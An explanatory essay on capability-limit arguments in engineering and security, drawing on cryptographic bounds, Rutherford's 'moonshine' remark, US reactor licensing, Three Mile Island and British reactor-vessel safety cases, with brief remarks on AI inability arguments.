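# Capability-limit arguments in engineering and security assurance: nuclear, cryptographic, industrial, intelligence and biosafety precedents, and what they mean for AI

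## What a capability-limit argument is, and three meanings of "cannot"

A capability-limit argument is an argument that a system is safe because a hazard, an adversary or the system itself cannot do a specific thing. An engineer makes one when she leaves the flood doors off a riverside pumping station because the river cannot rise high enough to reach it. A bank makes one when it sends encrypted account data over the internet because no eavesdropper can work out the key, as does a biologist who handles bacteria on an open bench because the strain cannot live outside the laboratory. Developers of AI models also argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks the skill to help anyone do serious harm, which writers on AI safety call an inability argument.

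People use capability-limit arguments largely to save money. If the river cannot reach the building, nobody has to pay for flood doors. But leaving out the doors also makes a mistake more harmful, because there may be no other protection if the limit turns out to be wrong. Nuclear regulators, cryptographers, intelligence services and biologists have all relied on such arguments. Only some of the limits held, and much depended on what people had meant by "cannot".

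### The parts of the argument

The pumping station, an invented case, is enough to show the parts. A complete argument for leaving off the doors would state:

- what has the limit: in this case nature, in the form of a river (elsewhere it may be an adversary, such as a codebreaker, or the system itself, such as a reactor core that loses power as it heats up);
- the limit, preferably as a number: the water will not rise more than six metres above its normal level;
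- the evidence: eighty years of gauge readings, say, and a model of how the valley drains after heavy rain;
- the conditions under which the limit holds: nobody straightens the river upstream, and future rainfall resembles that of the past eighty years;
- the protection that remains if the water comes higher anyway: a spare pump on the roof, staff who know how to shut the station down, or nothing.

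It is easy to write down the limit and the evidence and leave the conditions and the remaining protection unsaid.

How well past evidence supports a capability-limit argument depends on whether the limit belongs to a natural hazard, an adversary or the system itself. Eighty years of river levels are fairly direct evidence about next year's, because a river does not search for the low point in a flood wall. An adversary can read the argument and attack whichever condition is easiest to break, so a long period without a break-in may only mean that nobody tried hard. If the limit belongs to the system itself, its makers can remove it in the next version, sometimes without noticing.

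Someone who makes a barrier argument, by contrast, accepts that the harm can arrive but claims that something will stop it, as a flood door holds back a river. Engineers can test the door by pumping water against it, but they can't create a flood to find out how high the river can rise, so the evidence for a capability limit tends to be more indirect. A barrier argument can also contain a capability-limit argument. If the door holds against six metres of water, the claim that it will never face seven is a claim about what the river can do.

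### Safety cases, design bases and threat models

In engineering and security, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It usually combines barrier arguments with capability-limit arguments.

The design basis of a plant is the set of events and loads that the plant must withstand, such as an earthquake of a certain strength, a flood of a certain height, or the break of a certain pipe. Designers provide for what is in this set, and capability-limit arguments are one of the main reasons for leaving something out.

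A threat model is the security engineer's counterpart, a list of what an attacker is assumed to know, have and be able to do. Cryptographers have long chosen to assume that the attacker knows a great deal. Reyzin's lecture notes *Information-Theoretic Encryption* trace the habit to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who suggested in 1883 that the key is all one can hope to keep secret, and that the designer should assume the rest of the system is public. Under such a threat model, the attacker has the algorithm and the intercepted message, but lacks the key and any way of doing without it. The reasons for assuming he lacks these vary in strength.

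### Impossible in principle: the one-time pad

The strongest "cannot" rests on a law of nature or a mathematical proof. No machine can create energy from nothing, whatever its builder's budget. In cryptography, Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) proved a comparably strong result about the one-time pad, a cipher in which sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message.

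Suppose the message m is n bits long and the key k is n bits chosen at random, so that each of the 2^n possible keys is equally likely. The sender combines the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and sends the result, c = m ⊕ k. For any possible n-bit message m′, exactly one key, m′ ⊕ c, turns it into c. The chance of seeing this particular c is therefore 1 in 2^n whatever the message was, so an eavesdropper who sees it has no reason to think any message more or less likely than before. Trying every key does not help, because it produces every possible message of that length, with nothing to mark the true one.

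Shannon called this perfect secrecy. The proof does not depend on the attacker's computing power, so no future computer can weaken it. But the key must be truly random, secret, at least as long as the message, and never reused. If the two parties send two messages under one key, an eavesdropper can XOR the ciphertexts to cancel the key and obtain m₁ ⊕ m₂, which is often enough to recover both messages. Perfect secrecy is also narrower than security because it does not cover tampering. An attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted message.

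Refuting a "cannot" of this kind requires finding an error in the proof or the supposed law of nature, or showing that a condition fails. For the one-time pad, only a failed condition is a practical worry, because the theorem is mathematically proven, while its conditions depend on couriers, clerks and random-number generators.

### Too much work: computational infeasibility

A key as long as all the messages it will encrypt is hard to distribute, so most encryption reuses a short key. An attacker can then find the key in principle, and the security claim is that finding it takes more computation than the attacker can do. *Cryptography* (Stinson, 1995) gives the usual definition, which is that a system is computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least N operations, where N is a very large number. Cryptographers express N as a security level in bits, with n bits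 meaning about 2^n operations.

How large is very large? One way to find out is to ask what the work would cost in energy on the best machine that physics allows. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, that comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

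Suppose an attacker tries every 128-bit key and erases just one bit for each. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, keys, so at the Landauer limit the search would need about 10¹⁸ joules, or some 270 terawatt-hours. A one-gigawatt power station would take about 31 years to produce that much. This is a vast amount of energy for one key, but a rich state could supply it, and nothing in physics forbids the search. In the physics preprint *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, Riedinger (2026) estimates that a 65-megawatt data centre running at the Landauer limit for five years would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a single 128-bit key.

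With 256-bit keys, the number of candidates is squared and the energy needed rises to about 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. Riedinger takes the Sun's output over its remaining five billion years as 8 × 10⁴³ joules, or 1.6 × 10³⁴ joules a year. At that rate, the search would need all of the Sun's output for about 2 × 10²² years. Cooling the computer to 2.7 K, the temperature of the background radiation in space, reduces the energy needed by a factor of about a hundred. Even then, on Riedinger's figures, using all of the Sun's remaining output would give less than a 0.03-in-a-billion chance of finding the key.

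These figures are lower bounds, because existing computers use far more energy than the Landauer limit and testing a key requires erasing much more than one bit. In a mailing-list post, *GPG's vulnerability to brute force*, Hansen (2014) objected to someone who had counted each trial as a single bit flip, because the attacker has to set up the cipher again for every key, which multiplies the energy by a large factor.

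The calculation depends on the assumption that the computer works irreversibly. Landauer's minimum energy applies to erasing information. Ordinary logic gates take in two bits and put out one, so they lose information and must use at least that energy at every step. Each step of a reversible computer could be run backwards, so it loses no information and has no such minimum. May (1996) raised this exception on a mailing list, in reply to someone who had calculated that a 256-bit search would take the energy of some 509 million supernovas. May added that some people doubted whether anyone could build a reversible computer.

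The exception matters because the basic operations of quantum computers are reversible. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for searching through keys, also needs only about 2^(n/2) steps where ordinary search needs 2^n. Without the assumption of irreversibility, the minimum energy no longer includes the factor of 2^n. It includes only the energy needed to prepare the bits and read them out. On Riedinger's formula, that is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules for a 256-bit key at room temperature, compared with 10²² years of sunlight if the computation is irreversible.

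Riedinger derives a new lower bound for quantum computers. To recover an n-bit key, the energy used multiplied by the running time must be at least about ħ × 2^(n/2), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. This is far weaker than the classical bound, and would allow a 65-megawatt quantum data centre to recover a 256-bit key in under a tenth of a second. A key would need 394 bits to be as secure against that data centre as a 128-bit key is against the classical one. That is about three times the length, whereas the common advice is to double it. Nobody has anything close to such a machine, and Riedinger accepts that building one may be hard. He claims only that the power supply does not rule it out.

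So there are two ways to refute a claim of infeasibility. The attacker may have more resources than the defender forecast, or he may find a method that needs fewer steps. The second is more troubling, because all the energy figures above assume that he tries keys one after another. If a flaw in the cipher let him skip most of the keys, the calculation would be useless even though Landauer's limit still held. Stinson's definition refers to the best algorithm for breaking the system, but for the ciphers in daily use nobody has proved which algorithm that is, so people use the best one they know instead.

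### No known method

In *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2007, first published at Vietcrypt 2006), Rogaway describes a clear case of this substitution. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, a kind of fingerprint. Cryptographers want it to be collision-resistant, which means roughly that nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint. The obvious way to make that precise is to require that no efficient program outputs such a pair.

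No hash function meets the requirement. There are more texts than fingerprints, so at least two texts, X and X′, must share one. A program that prints X and X′ therefore exists, and it is short, fast and always right, but no human being knows what to put in it. Rogaway concludes that people use "collision-resistant" to mean that there is "no efficient algorithm known to man" for finding a collision. This is a statement about human knowledge, and he grants that it seems to lie outside mathematics.

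Rogaway gets around this difficulty by using the ignorance in a proof without trying to define it. Software that signs a document usually hashes it first and then signs the hash, so anyone who finds two documents with the same hash, called a collision, can move a signature from one to the other. The traditional theorem would say that if a program for forging signatures exists, then a program for finding collisions exists, which is worthless because the second program exists anyway. Rogaway instead gives an explicit recipe that turns any working method of forgery into either a collision or a break of the underlying signature scheme. Anyone who knows how to forge signatures would then know how to do one of two things that specialists have tried and failed to do. Nobody has proved that forgery is impossible, but the unproved assumptions are now confined to a few well-studied problems instead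 of being spread across every product that uses a hash. Public-key encryption, which protects most internet traffic, rests on similar unproved assumptions.

It also matters whose ignorance counts. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* takes the claim to mean that no human being knows the algorithm, then adds "at least so far as we know", a necessary qualification because someone who has found a method may have good reason to keep it secret.

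A single working method, from anyone, refutes a claim that there is "no known method". That method need not cost much, and it may appear without warning. The evidence for the claim is a record of failed attempts, and its strength depends on how skilled the people who made them were and how hard they tried. Twenty years of failed public attacks by specialists with reputations to gain are respectable evidence. A designer who has thought about the problem for an afternoon can also say "there is no known way to do this", but has very little evidence for it.

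### Moonshine

In ordinary speech, people often drop the word "known" from the sentence, and a statement about current knowledge starts to sound like a law of nature. Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power is a good example because some of the stages are on record.

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, addressed the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them from an accelerator. Each split released a great deal of energy for its size, and newspapers had begun to write about limitless power. According to the report in The Times, reproduced in the blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford called bombardment a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that people who hoped to draw power from it were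 "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people received the discovery, quotes him with the qualification "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

This was right as a statement about accelerators. Rutherford said in a 1936 lecture that splitting a lithium nucleus released some 17 million electronvolts, but that only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. If each proton carries a million electronvolts, the experimenter puts in nearly six million times as much energy as he gets back.

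Press reports weakened or dropped the hedges. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in Nature, said of hopes for power from transmutation that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times ran a cable in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the heading "A theory exploded", which said experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. The Stratford Evening Post headed its version, in *Splitting the Atom* (1933), "Scientists' hopes blasted". No experiment had proved that the hopes were false. Physicists had found only that one method used more energy than it released, and they did not yet have another.

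Some people at the time kept the distinction. Badash and colleagues report that the physicist H. H. Sheldon refused to believe that the discovery of new principles was over. They also report that Lev Landau, asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, said that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that the problem would be solved if somebody found a reaction that was set off by neutrons and released more of them. Leo Szilard recalled in *England 1933* that he had already thought of how a chain reaction might work in the autumn of 1933, while walking through London and thinking about Rutherford's remark.

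These two had noticed that Rutherford's calculation comes out hopeless only if the experimenter must accelerate every projectile. In a chain reaction, each split nucleus releases the neutrons that split the next, and nobody has to accelerate them because they carry no charge and the nucleus does not repel them. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium where they had expected radium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained the result as the nucleus splitting in two and releasing about 200 million electronvolts. Rutherford's figures for protons on lithium were still as good as ever, but they no longer mattered.

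It is hard to say how much of this Rutherford foresaw. *Advent calendar #23* cites the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a new weapon. Badash and colleagues are more cautious, but they note that around 1930 he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. They also note that by 1936 he was saying in public that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities. If either reading is right, the public took Rutherford's "cannot" to be firmer than he believed it was.

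### Too unlikely to count

People often use the same words for a fourth, weaker claim, that the event could happen but is so unlikely that nobody needs to prepare for it. In 1922, for example, the chemist Francis Aston considered whether turning hydrogen into helium might run out of control and detonate all the water on Earth. He judged the probability "too remote to be considered seriously", but gave no figure in the passage that Badash and colleagues quote.

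Nuclear licensing made this kind of judgement into a working category, the "incredible" event, which is so unlikely that the design and the licence need not provide for it. Where there are data, engineers may express the chance as a return period, the average interval between events of at least a given size. A 10,000-year flood has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, or about 0.4 per cent over the forty-year life of one plant. If a hundred plants on unconnected rivers each face these odds, the chance that at least one has such a flood in forty years is about one in three, so a risk that seems negligible to each operator may not seem negligible to the regulator of them all.

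This claim is also the hardest to refute. A single collision refutes the claim that nobody can find collisions, but a single flood is compatible with a return period of 10,000 years, and the estimators can always attribute it to bad luck. Observation alone will seldom settle the matter, since few rivers have even 200 years of readings. Critics have to challenge the model that mostly produced the estimate.

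## US reactor licensing and the accidents it called incredible

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, at first relied on distance to protect the public. A 1950 rule of thumb set the radius of empty land around a reactor, in miles, at one hundredth of the square root of its thermal power in kilowatts. A 1,000-kilowatt research reactor needed about a third of a mile, but a power station producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would have needed more than 17 miles. Few utilities could buy that much land, so the industry offered to put each reactor inside a containment building, a sealed structure designed to hold in anything the reactor released.

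The AEC's staff assessed a reactor's containment shell on paper against the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident they thought could really happen. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. The applicant calculated how much radioactivity would leak from the containment and what dose it would give someone at the edge of the site. The siting rules of 1962 allowed a whole-body dose of 25 rem in the first two hours. The staff reasoned that a plant that could cope with the worst credible accident could also cope with lesser ones.

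During the 1960s the AEC replaced the single accident with a set of design basis accidents. In 1971 it sorted accidents into nine classes for the environmental statements that a new law required. Class 8 held the design basis accidents, and Class 9 held more severe successions of failures, which applicants did not have to analyse. Wellock (2021) explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC put the probability of a major Class 9 accident at about 1 in 100 million and considered such an accident not credible. Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work after Congress broke up the AEC in 1974.

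### Consequences without probabilities

The AEC already had an estimate of the damage such an accident could do. In 1957, when Congress was deciding who would pay for a reactor disaster, Brookhaven National Laboratory produced a study, WASH-740. WASH-740 assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts, who put the chance at about one in a million per reactor-year, but it admitted that nobody knew the figure or ever would.

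Opponents of nuclear power cited the estimated deaths, and the AEC had only expert opinion to answer them with. Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update in 1964, expecting better news, but reactors had become larger and the new worst case was perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC then hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, to estimate the probability of a major accident from the few operating records available. The contractor could conclude only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, a rate that would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined failure data with judgement, put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff thought these figures useless, and the agency did not release the update until 1973.

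Until 1966 the AEC did not need to estimate the probability of a severe accident, because it trusted the containment to hold. Then reviewers of two large new reactors realised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment as well. This possibility became known as the "China syndrome", a joke about where the core would end up. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that before this "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero". Afterwards he and his colleagues had to replace the barrier argument with the claim that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to matter.

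An AEC task force recommended making emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. The AEC also moved research money from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. This was a reasonable way to prevent meltdowns, but it left people knowing less about what would happen if one happened.

Other agencies noticed that the AEC had not explained its reasoning. In March 1973 the President's Council on Environmental Quality passed on a complaint from the Environmental Protection Agency that if the AEC was telling the world that Class 9 accidents were incredible, "they should tell the world why they think so".

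### How to calculate a probability nobody has observed

The AEC's staff had an informal target of one in 10 million per reactor-year for any single route to a major accident. Direct observation could not show that reactors met it. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the target would take about 30 million reactor-years without the accident, or 30,000 years from a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Engineers therefore tried to calculate the probability by combining the rates of failures common enough to count.

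One method is the fault tree, which Bell Labs developed in 1962 for the US missile programme. The analyst starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Wellock reproduces an early teaching example, a domestic hot-water tank. The tank bursts (F) if the relief valve fails to lift (A) and the gas also stays on, because the thermostat (B), the controller (C) or the gas valve (D) has failed. In symbols,

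F = A(B + C + D).

Analysts multiply the probabilities of failures joined by "and" if the failures are independent, and add the probabilities of those joined by "or" if the probabilities are small. Suppose the relief valve has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and each of the other three parts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year. Analysts can then estimate the chance of a burst as 0.01 × 0.003, or 3 in 100,000 a year, without having to observe 100,000 tanks.

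An event tree runs the other way. The analyst starts with something going wrong and asks at each stage whether the next safety system works, so that the tree branches at every answer. Take an invented reactor:

1. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years.
2. Either of two emergency pumps can keep the core cool. Each fails to start 1 time in 100, so a fault tree gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, for both failing. The chance of a melted core is 1 in 10 million per reactor-year.
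3. The containment fails 1 time in 10. The chance of a large release is 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, the same as the AEC's figure for Class 9.

None of the inputs is remarkable. The tiny answer comes from multiplying them, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

Now suppose that one in ten of each pump's failures has a cause that stops both pumps, such as a flood in the pump room or a technician setting the same switch wrongly on both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared cause stops both pumps 1 time in 1,000, and the remaining, independent failures add 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. Both pumps now fail together about 1.08 times in 1,000, which is about eleven times as often as before, though each pump is as reliable as it was. A third identical pump barely helps, because the shared cause still stops all three 1 time in 1,000. If their failures were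 independent, all three would fail together only once in a million demands.

The third step has the same weakness. People had realised in 1966 that a molten core could itself breach the containment, so the analyst can't use a general figure for how often containments fail.

Experts disagreed widely about how likely a reactor's shutdown system was to fail. About once a year, every plant had a disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater, that required the control rods to stop the reactor. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety, estimated that the rods would fail about once in 1,000 attempts, allowing for the chance that a single cause could disable several components at once. With 1,000 reactors, that meant about one failure a year. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, and all four American reactor manufacturers argued that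 such a failure was not credible. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

In February 1983 a Westinghouse-designed reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically twice in four days. Either of two circuit breakers should have released the control rods, but both stuck, and investigators blamed poor maintenance of the same part in each. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. American power reactors had by then run for less than a thousand reactor-years in total, so Epler's estimate looks about right, while the manufacturers' claim looks far too optimistic.

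### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, to do the calculation for whole power stations. Hanauer wanted the study but was uneasy about it, and asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Some commissioners mainly hoped for good publicity. In May 1973, before he had done much work on the fault trees, Rasmussen gave them a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects, and they let him go ahead.

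Nearly 60 experts worked on the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400. They took two real plants, one of each main American type, and drew event trees from the ways an accident might start. They used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, with component data from nuclear plants and other industries. They then modelled how wind would carry the radioactivity to people living nearby.

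The August 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, and the 1975 final report put it at about 1 in 20,000. The final figure was fifty times the one in a million that people had been repeating since the 1950s. The team expected most melts to kill few people, so its estimate of the overall risk was still low. But the largest contributors to that risk were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, not the large pipe break on which licensing had concentrated. This surprised Rasmussen. The AEC's leaders had hoped the study would persuade the public that reactors were safe, but it gave outsiders a good reason to doubt the Class 9 exclusion.

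The team gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five in each direction. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC that it could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but that the error bounds were greatly understated. The group blamed thin data and poor statistics, and it doubted that analysts could ever be sure they had listed all the important accidents. It still wanted regulators to use the method more.

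The team's treatment of common causes shows why the bounds were too narrow. Where the team thought two failures might be linked but did not know how closely, it multiplied the lowest and highest possible probabilities of both happening and took the square root. For the two pumps above, the lowest is 1 in 10,000, if they fail independently, and the highest is 1 in 100, if they always fail together, so the formula gives 1 in 1,000. That happens to be close to the answer worked out above, but the formula uses no information about how closely the pumps' failures are linked, and for a different pair it could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

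In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had an accident while running at 97 per cent of full power. John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the presidential inquiry, wrote in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979) that it began with an "extremely small and unimportant malfunction". The first failure came at 36 seconds after 4 a.m., when a pump supplying water to the steam generators stopped (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*). The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor's own cooling water, which therefore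 grew hotter and rose in pressure.

As designed, a relief valve opened to release excess pressure, and the control rods stopped the chain reaction within seconds. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it. The operators thought it had shut because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only that the electrical signal to shut the valve had been sent. They had no direct indication of the valve's position. Backup pumps for the steam generators had also started, but someone had left valves closed on their pipes, and the operators took eight minutes to discover this.

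About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor. If the operators had left them running, the pumps would probably have kept the core covered. But the operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so they judged it by the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit that normally holds steam above its water. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the circuit boiled and the steam pushed more water up into the pressuriser, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water.

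The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure. So within five minutes they shut off one of the two running emergency pumps and cut back the flow from the other. Over the next two hours the core began to boil dry. The valve had been open for well over two hours before anyone closed a second valve behind it. By then the core was severely damaged, and examinations in the 1980s showed that about half of it had melted.

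Each event in this sequence seems ordinary. Pumps stop, relief valves stick, and maintenance crews leave valves in the wrong position. Even when the operators cut the emergency water, they were applying their training. The sequence lay outside the design basis because of how analysts chose which accidents to consider. They generally started with one event and added one further equipment failure, and they assumed that emergency cooling would keep running once it had started. They also assumed that a plant able to survive a large break could survive a small one, but a small break can be a different kind of problem. In a large break, the pressure and the water level both fall, and automatic systems must act before anyone has time to interfere. A leak at the top of the pressuriser sends the two readings in opposite directions, and operators have hours in which they can misread them and intervene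 wrongly.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Operators had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open there after a loss of feedwater. The operators saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency water. After about twenty minutes they recognised the leak and closed the second valve. The core was undamaged because the reactor was new and running at only 9 per cent power, so there was little heat to remove.

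Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, saw what could have happened at full power. In February 1978, Dunn wrote to colleagues that the core might well have lost its water cover, and he proposed new instructions telling operators to leave the emergency pumps running. Another department asked whether the instructions might cause other problems, and the question was still unresolved when the Three Mile Island operators turned their pumps down.

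The event caused no damage, so under a system built around limits, a reviewer could conclude that the plant had stayed within its design basis. It mattered because the safety argument assumed that emergency cooling would stay on, and in this event it did not. GAO, the investigative office that reports to Congress, reviewed eight inquiries into the Three Mile Island accident. In *Three Mile Island* (GAO, 1980), it concluded that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had treated most of them as unimportant because of its strategy for licensing and design.

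### What the inquiries changed

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that improper actions by poorly trained staff had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident. *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, in Physics Today, took its headline from the commission's main conclusion, which covered regulators and manufacturers as well as plant staff. The commission criticised the focus on large breaks, which equipment has to handle by itself, at the expense of slower accidents whose outcome depends on the operators.

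A second inquiry, which the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led for the NRC, dealt more directly with the line between credible and incredible accidents. It reported in January 1980 that reviewing a fixed list of design basis accidents was no longer sufficient, because the list omitted some important accidents. It recommended choosing which accidents to review by their contribution to risk, with help from the quantitative methods in WASH-1400. The NRC's staff had meanwhile told a licensing board that Three Mile Island had been a Class 9 accident.

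In June 1980 the NRC withdrew the nine-class scheme and began requiring environmental statements to consider accidents that melt the core, giving their probabilities as well as their consequences. But it did not generally reopen finished reviews, and it continued to license safety systems against design basis accidents. Over the following years it added rules for particular accidents outside that set, including a 1984 rule on the failure to shut down that Epler had warned about.

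### Did the old approach work anyway?

Defenders of the old approach can point out that the accident had very little effect outside the plant. Of the tens of millions of curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the core, about 15 escaped, and the average dose to people living within 50 miles was around one millirem, far less than they receive from natural sources in a year. The containment held even though half the core melted. This was not entirely luck, because the 1962 siting rules required applicants to assume a substantial meltdown when they calculated how much radioactivity might leak from the building. Regulators had called such a meltdown incredible but still required a barrier in case it happened. On this view, conservative design protects against accidents that nobody has analysed, because a structure with ample margin can withstand more than the specific accidents its designers considered.

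That is a good argument for containment buildings but a weaker defence of leaving Class 9 accidents unanalysed, because whether a margin is ample depends on the load. Hot fuel cladding reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, and NRC rules required emergency cooling that would limit the reaction to 1 per cent of the cladding. At Three Mile Island, nearly half of it reacted. Almost ten hours into the accident, the hydrogen burned inside the containment and raised the pressure by about 28 pounds per square inch. The building withstood this because its designers had designed it for 60, to contain the steam from a large pipe break.

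Several other American plants had containments with design pressures of 15 pounds per square inch or less, because they relied on large beds of ice to condense steam, but the ice could not remove hydrogen. Such containments can withstand more than their design pressure, so it isn't certain that the same burn would have broken one, but none had been licensed on the basis that it could survive. The NRC later required the plants' owners to install igniters, which burn off hydrogen in small amounts before it can build up.

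## British reactor vessels whose failure is treated as incredible

Engineers design a containment building to hold the steam from a broken pipe, but not to withstand the bursting of the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel vessel that holds the core and its cooling water. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, that water is at about 300 °C and more than 150 times atmospheric pressure. Emergency pumps can refill the vessel after a pipe breaks, and engineers can add spare pumps in case one fails, although they cannot add a spare vessel. If the vessel splits open, it can no longer hold the water the pumps supply, and flying steel may damage the containment too.

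British engineers say that such a component has no "line of protection". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, advises its inspectors on these components in *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024). A sudden, complete rupture would almost certainly have unacceptable consequences, so the applicant has to show that it is unlikely enough to discount. ONR does not encourage safety cases of this kind, and warns applicants not to use one just to avoid analysing consequences. The burden of proof is high, whereas the American regulators who set aside Class 9 accidents hardly explained why.

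*The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* (Bullough, Burdekin and colleagues, 2001), written on behalf of TAGSI, an advisory group on the structural integrity of nuclear plant, describes how to show that a failure is incredible, which it defines as having a frequency below 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) a year. Conventional pressure vessels have a demonstrated failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ a year, so a reactor vessel's rate has to be a hundred times lower to meet that definition.

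### What a clean record can show

No pressure vessel of a water-cooled power reactor has burst in service. To see how much this proves, suppose that vessels burst at a constant rate of r per vessel-year. The chance of seeing no bursts in n vessel-years is then e^(−rn). Statisticians usually reject any value of r that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives the highest rate that survives:

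r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. The same rule limits what anyone can conclude from any run of independent trials without a failure, including tests of an AI model.

ONR estimates that the world's water-cooled reactors had accumulated about 15,000 reactor-years of operation by the end of 2015. About 400 such reactors have been running since, so the total is now about 20,000. The number of vessel-years is slightly lower, because some designs have many pressure tubes instead of one vessel. With n = 20,000, the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁷ a year would take 30 million vessel-years without a burst, the same number that the AEC's target of one in 10 million would have required.

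The other evidence therefore has to cover a factor of 1,500. An applicant can reduce this factor to 100 by using the record of conventional vessels, but then has to argue that reactor vessels are at least as reliable. Reactor vessels are generally built to higher standards, but their walls are thicker, and neutrons from the core make the steel more brittle over the years.

ONR accepts that no safety case can formally prove such a low failure rate, and it also limits how low a rate an applicant can claim. It considers it implausible that anyone could justify a rate much below 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per vessel-year, however good the arguments.

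### Four lines of evidence

Where physical layers of protection are impossible, Bullough and colleagues recommend layers of argument. The safety case has several "legs", each based on a different idea, so that a mistake in one should leave the others standing. They call this "Conceptual Defence in Depth". British applicants commonly use four lines of evidence:

- **Design and manufacture.** The designer uses a proven steel and a recognised code, and the manufacturer controls the composition, forging, welding and heat treatment.
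- **Testing.** Before the reactor starts up, engineers fill the vessel with water and raise the pressure above its normal level.
- **Fracture analysis.** Analysts calculate the largest crack that the vessel could tolerate at the end of its life, and inspectors show that they can find much smaller ones.
- **Forewarning of failure.** Operators look for leaks, inspect the vessel periodically, and test samples of its steel to see how brittle it has become.

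Fracture analysis does much of the work. A crack concentrates stress at its tip, and the steel's resistance to a growing crack is its fracture toughness, K. In the simplest case, leaving out a factor for the shape of the crack and the wall, a crack of depth a starts to run when the stress σ satisfies σ√(πa) = K. The largest tolerable crack is therefore

a = K² / (πσ²).

Because toughness enters as a square, steel that loses 30 per cent of its toughness can tolerate a crack only about half as deep.

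ONR looks for a margin of at least two, calculated by dividing the crack size that a vessel can tolerate at the end of its life by the size that inspectors can reliably find plus any growth in service. Suppose inspectors can reliably find any crack deeper than 15 mm, and a crack they miss might grow by 3 mm. If the vessel can tolerate a 40 mm crack, the margin is 40/18, or about 2.2. If its steel becomes more brittle than expected and it can tolerate only 30 mm, the margin falls to about 1.7 and the safety case no longer meets the target.

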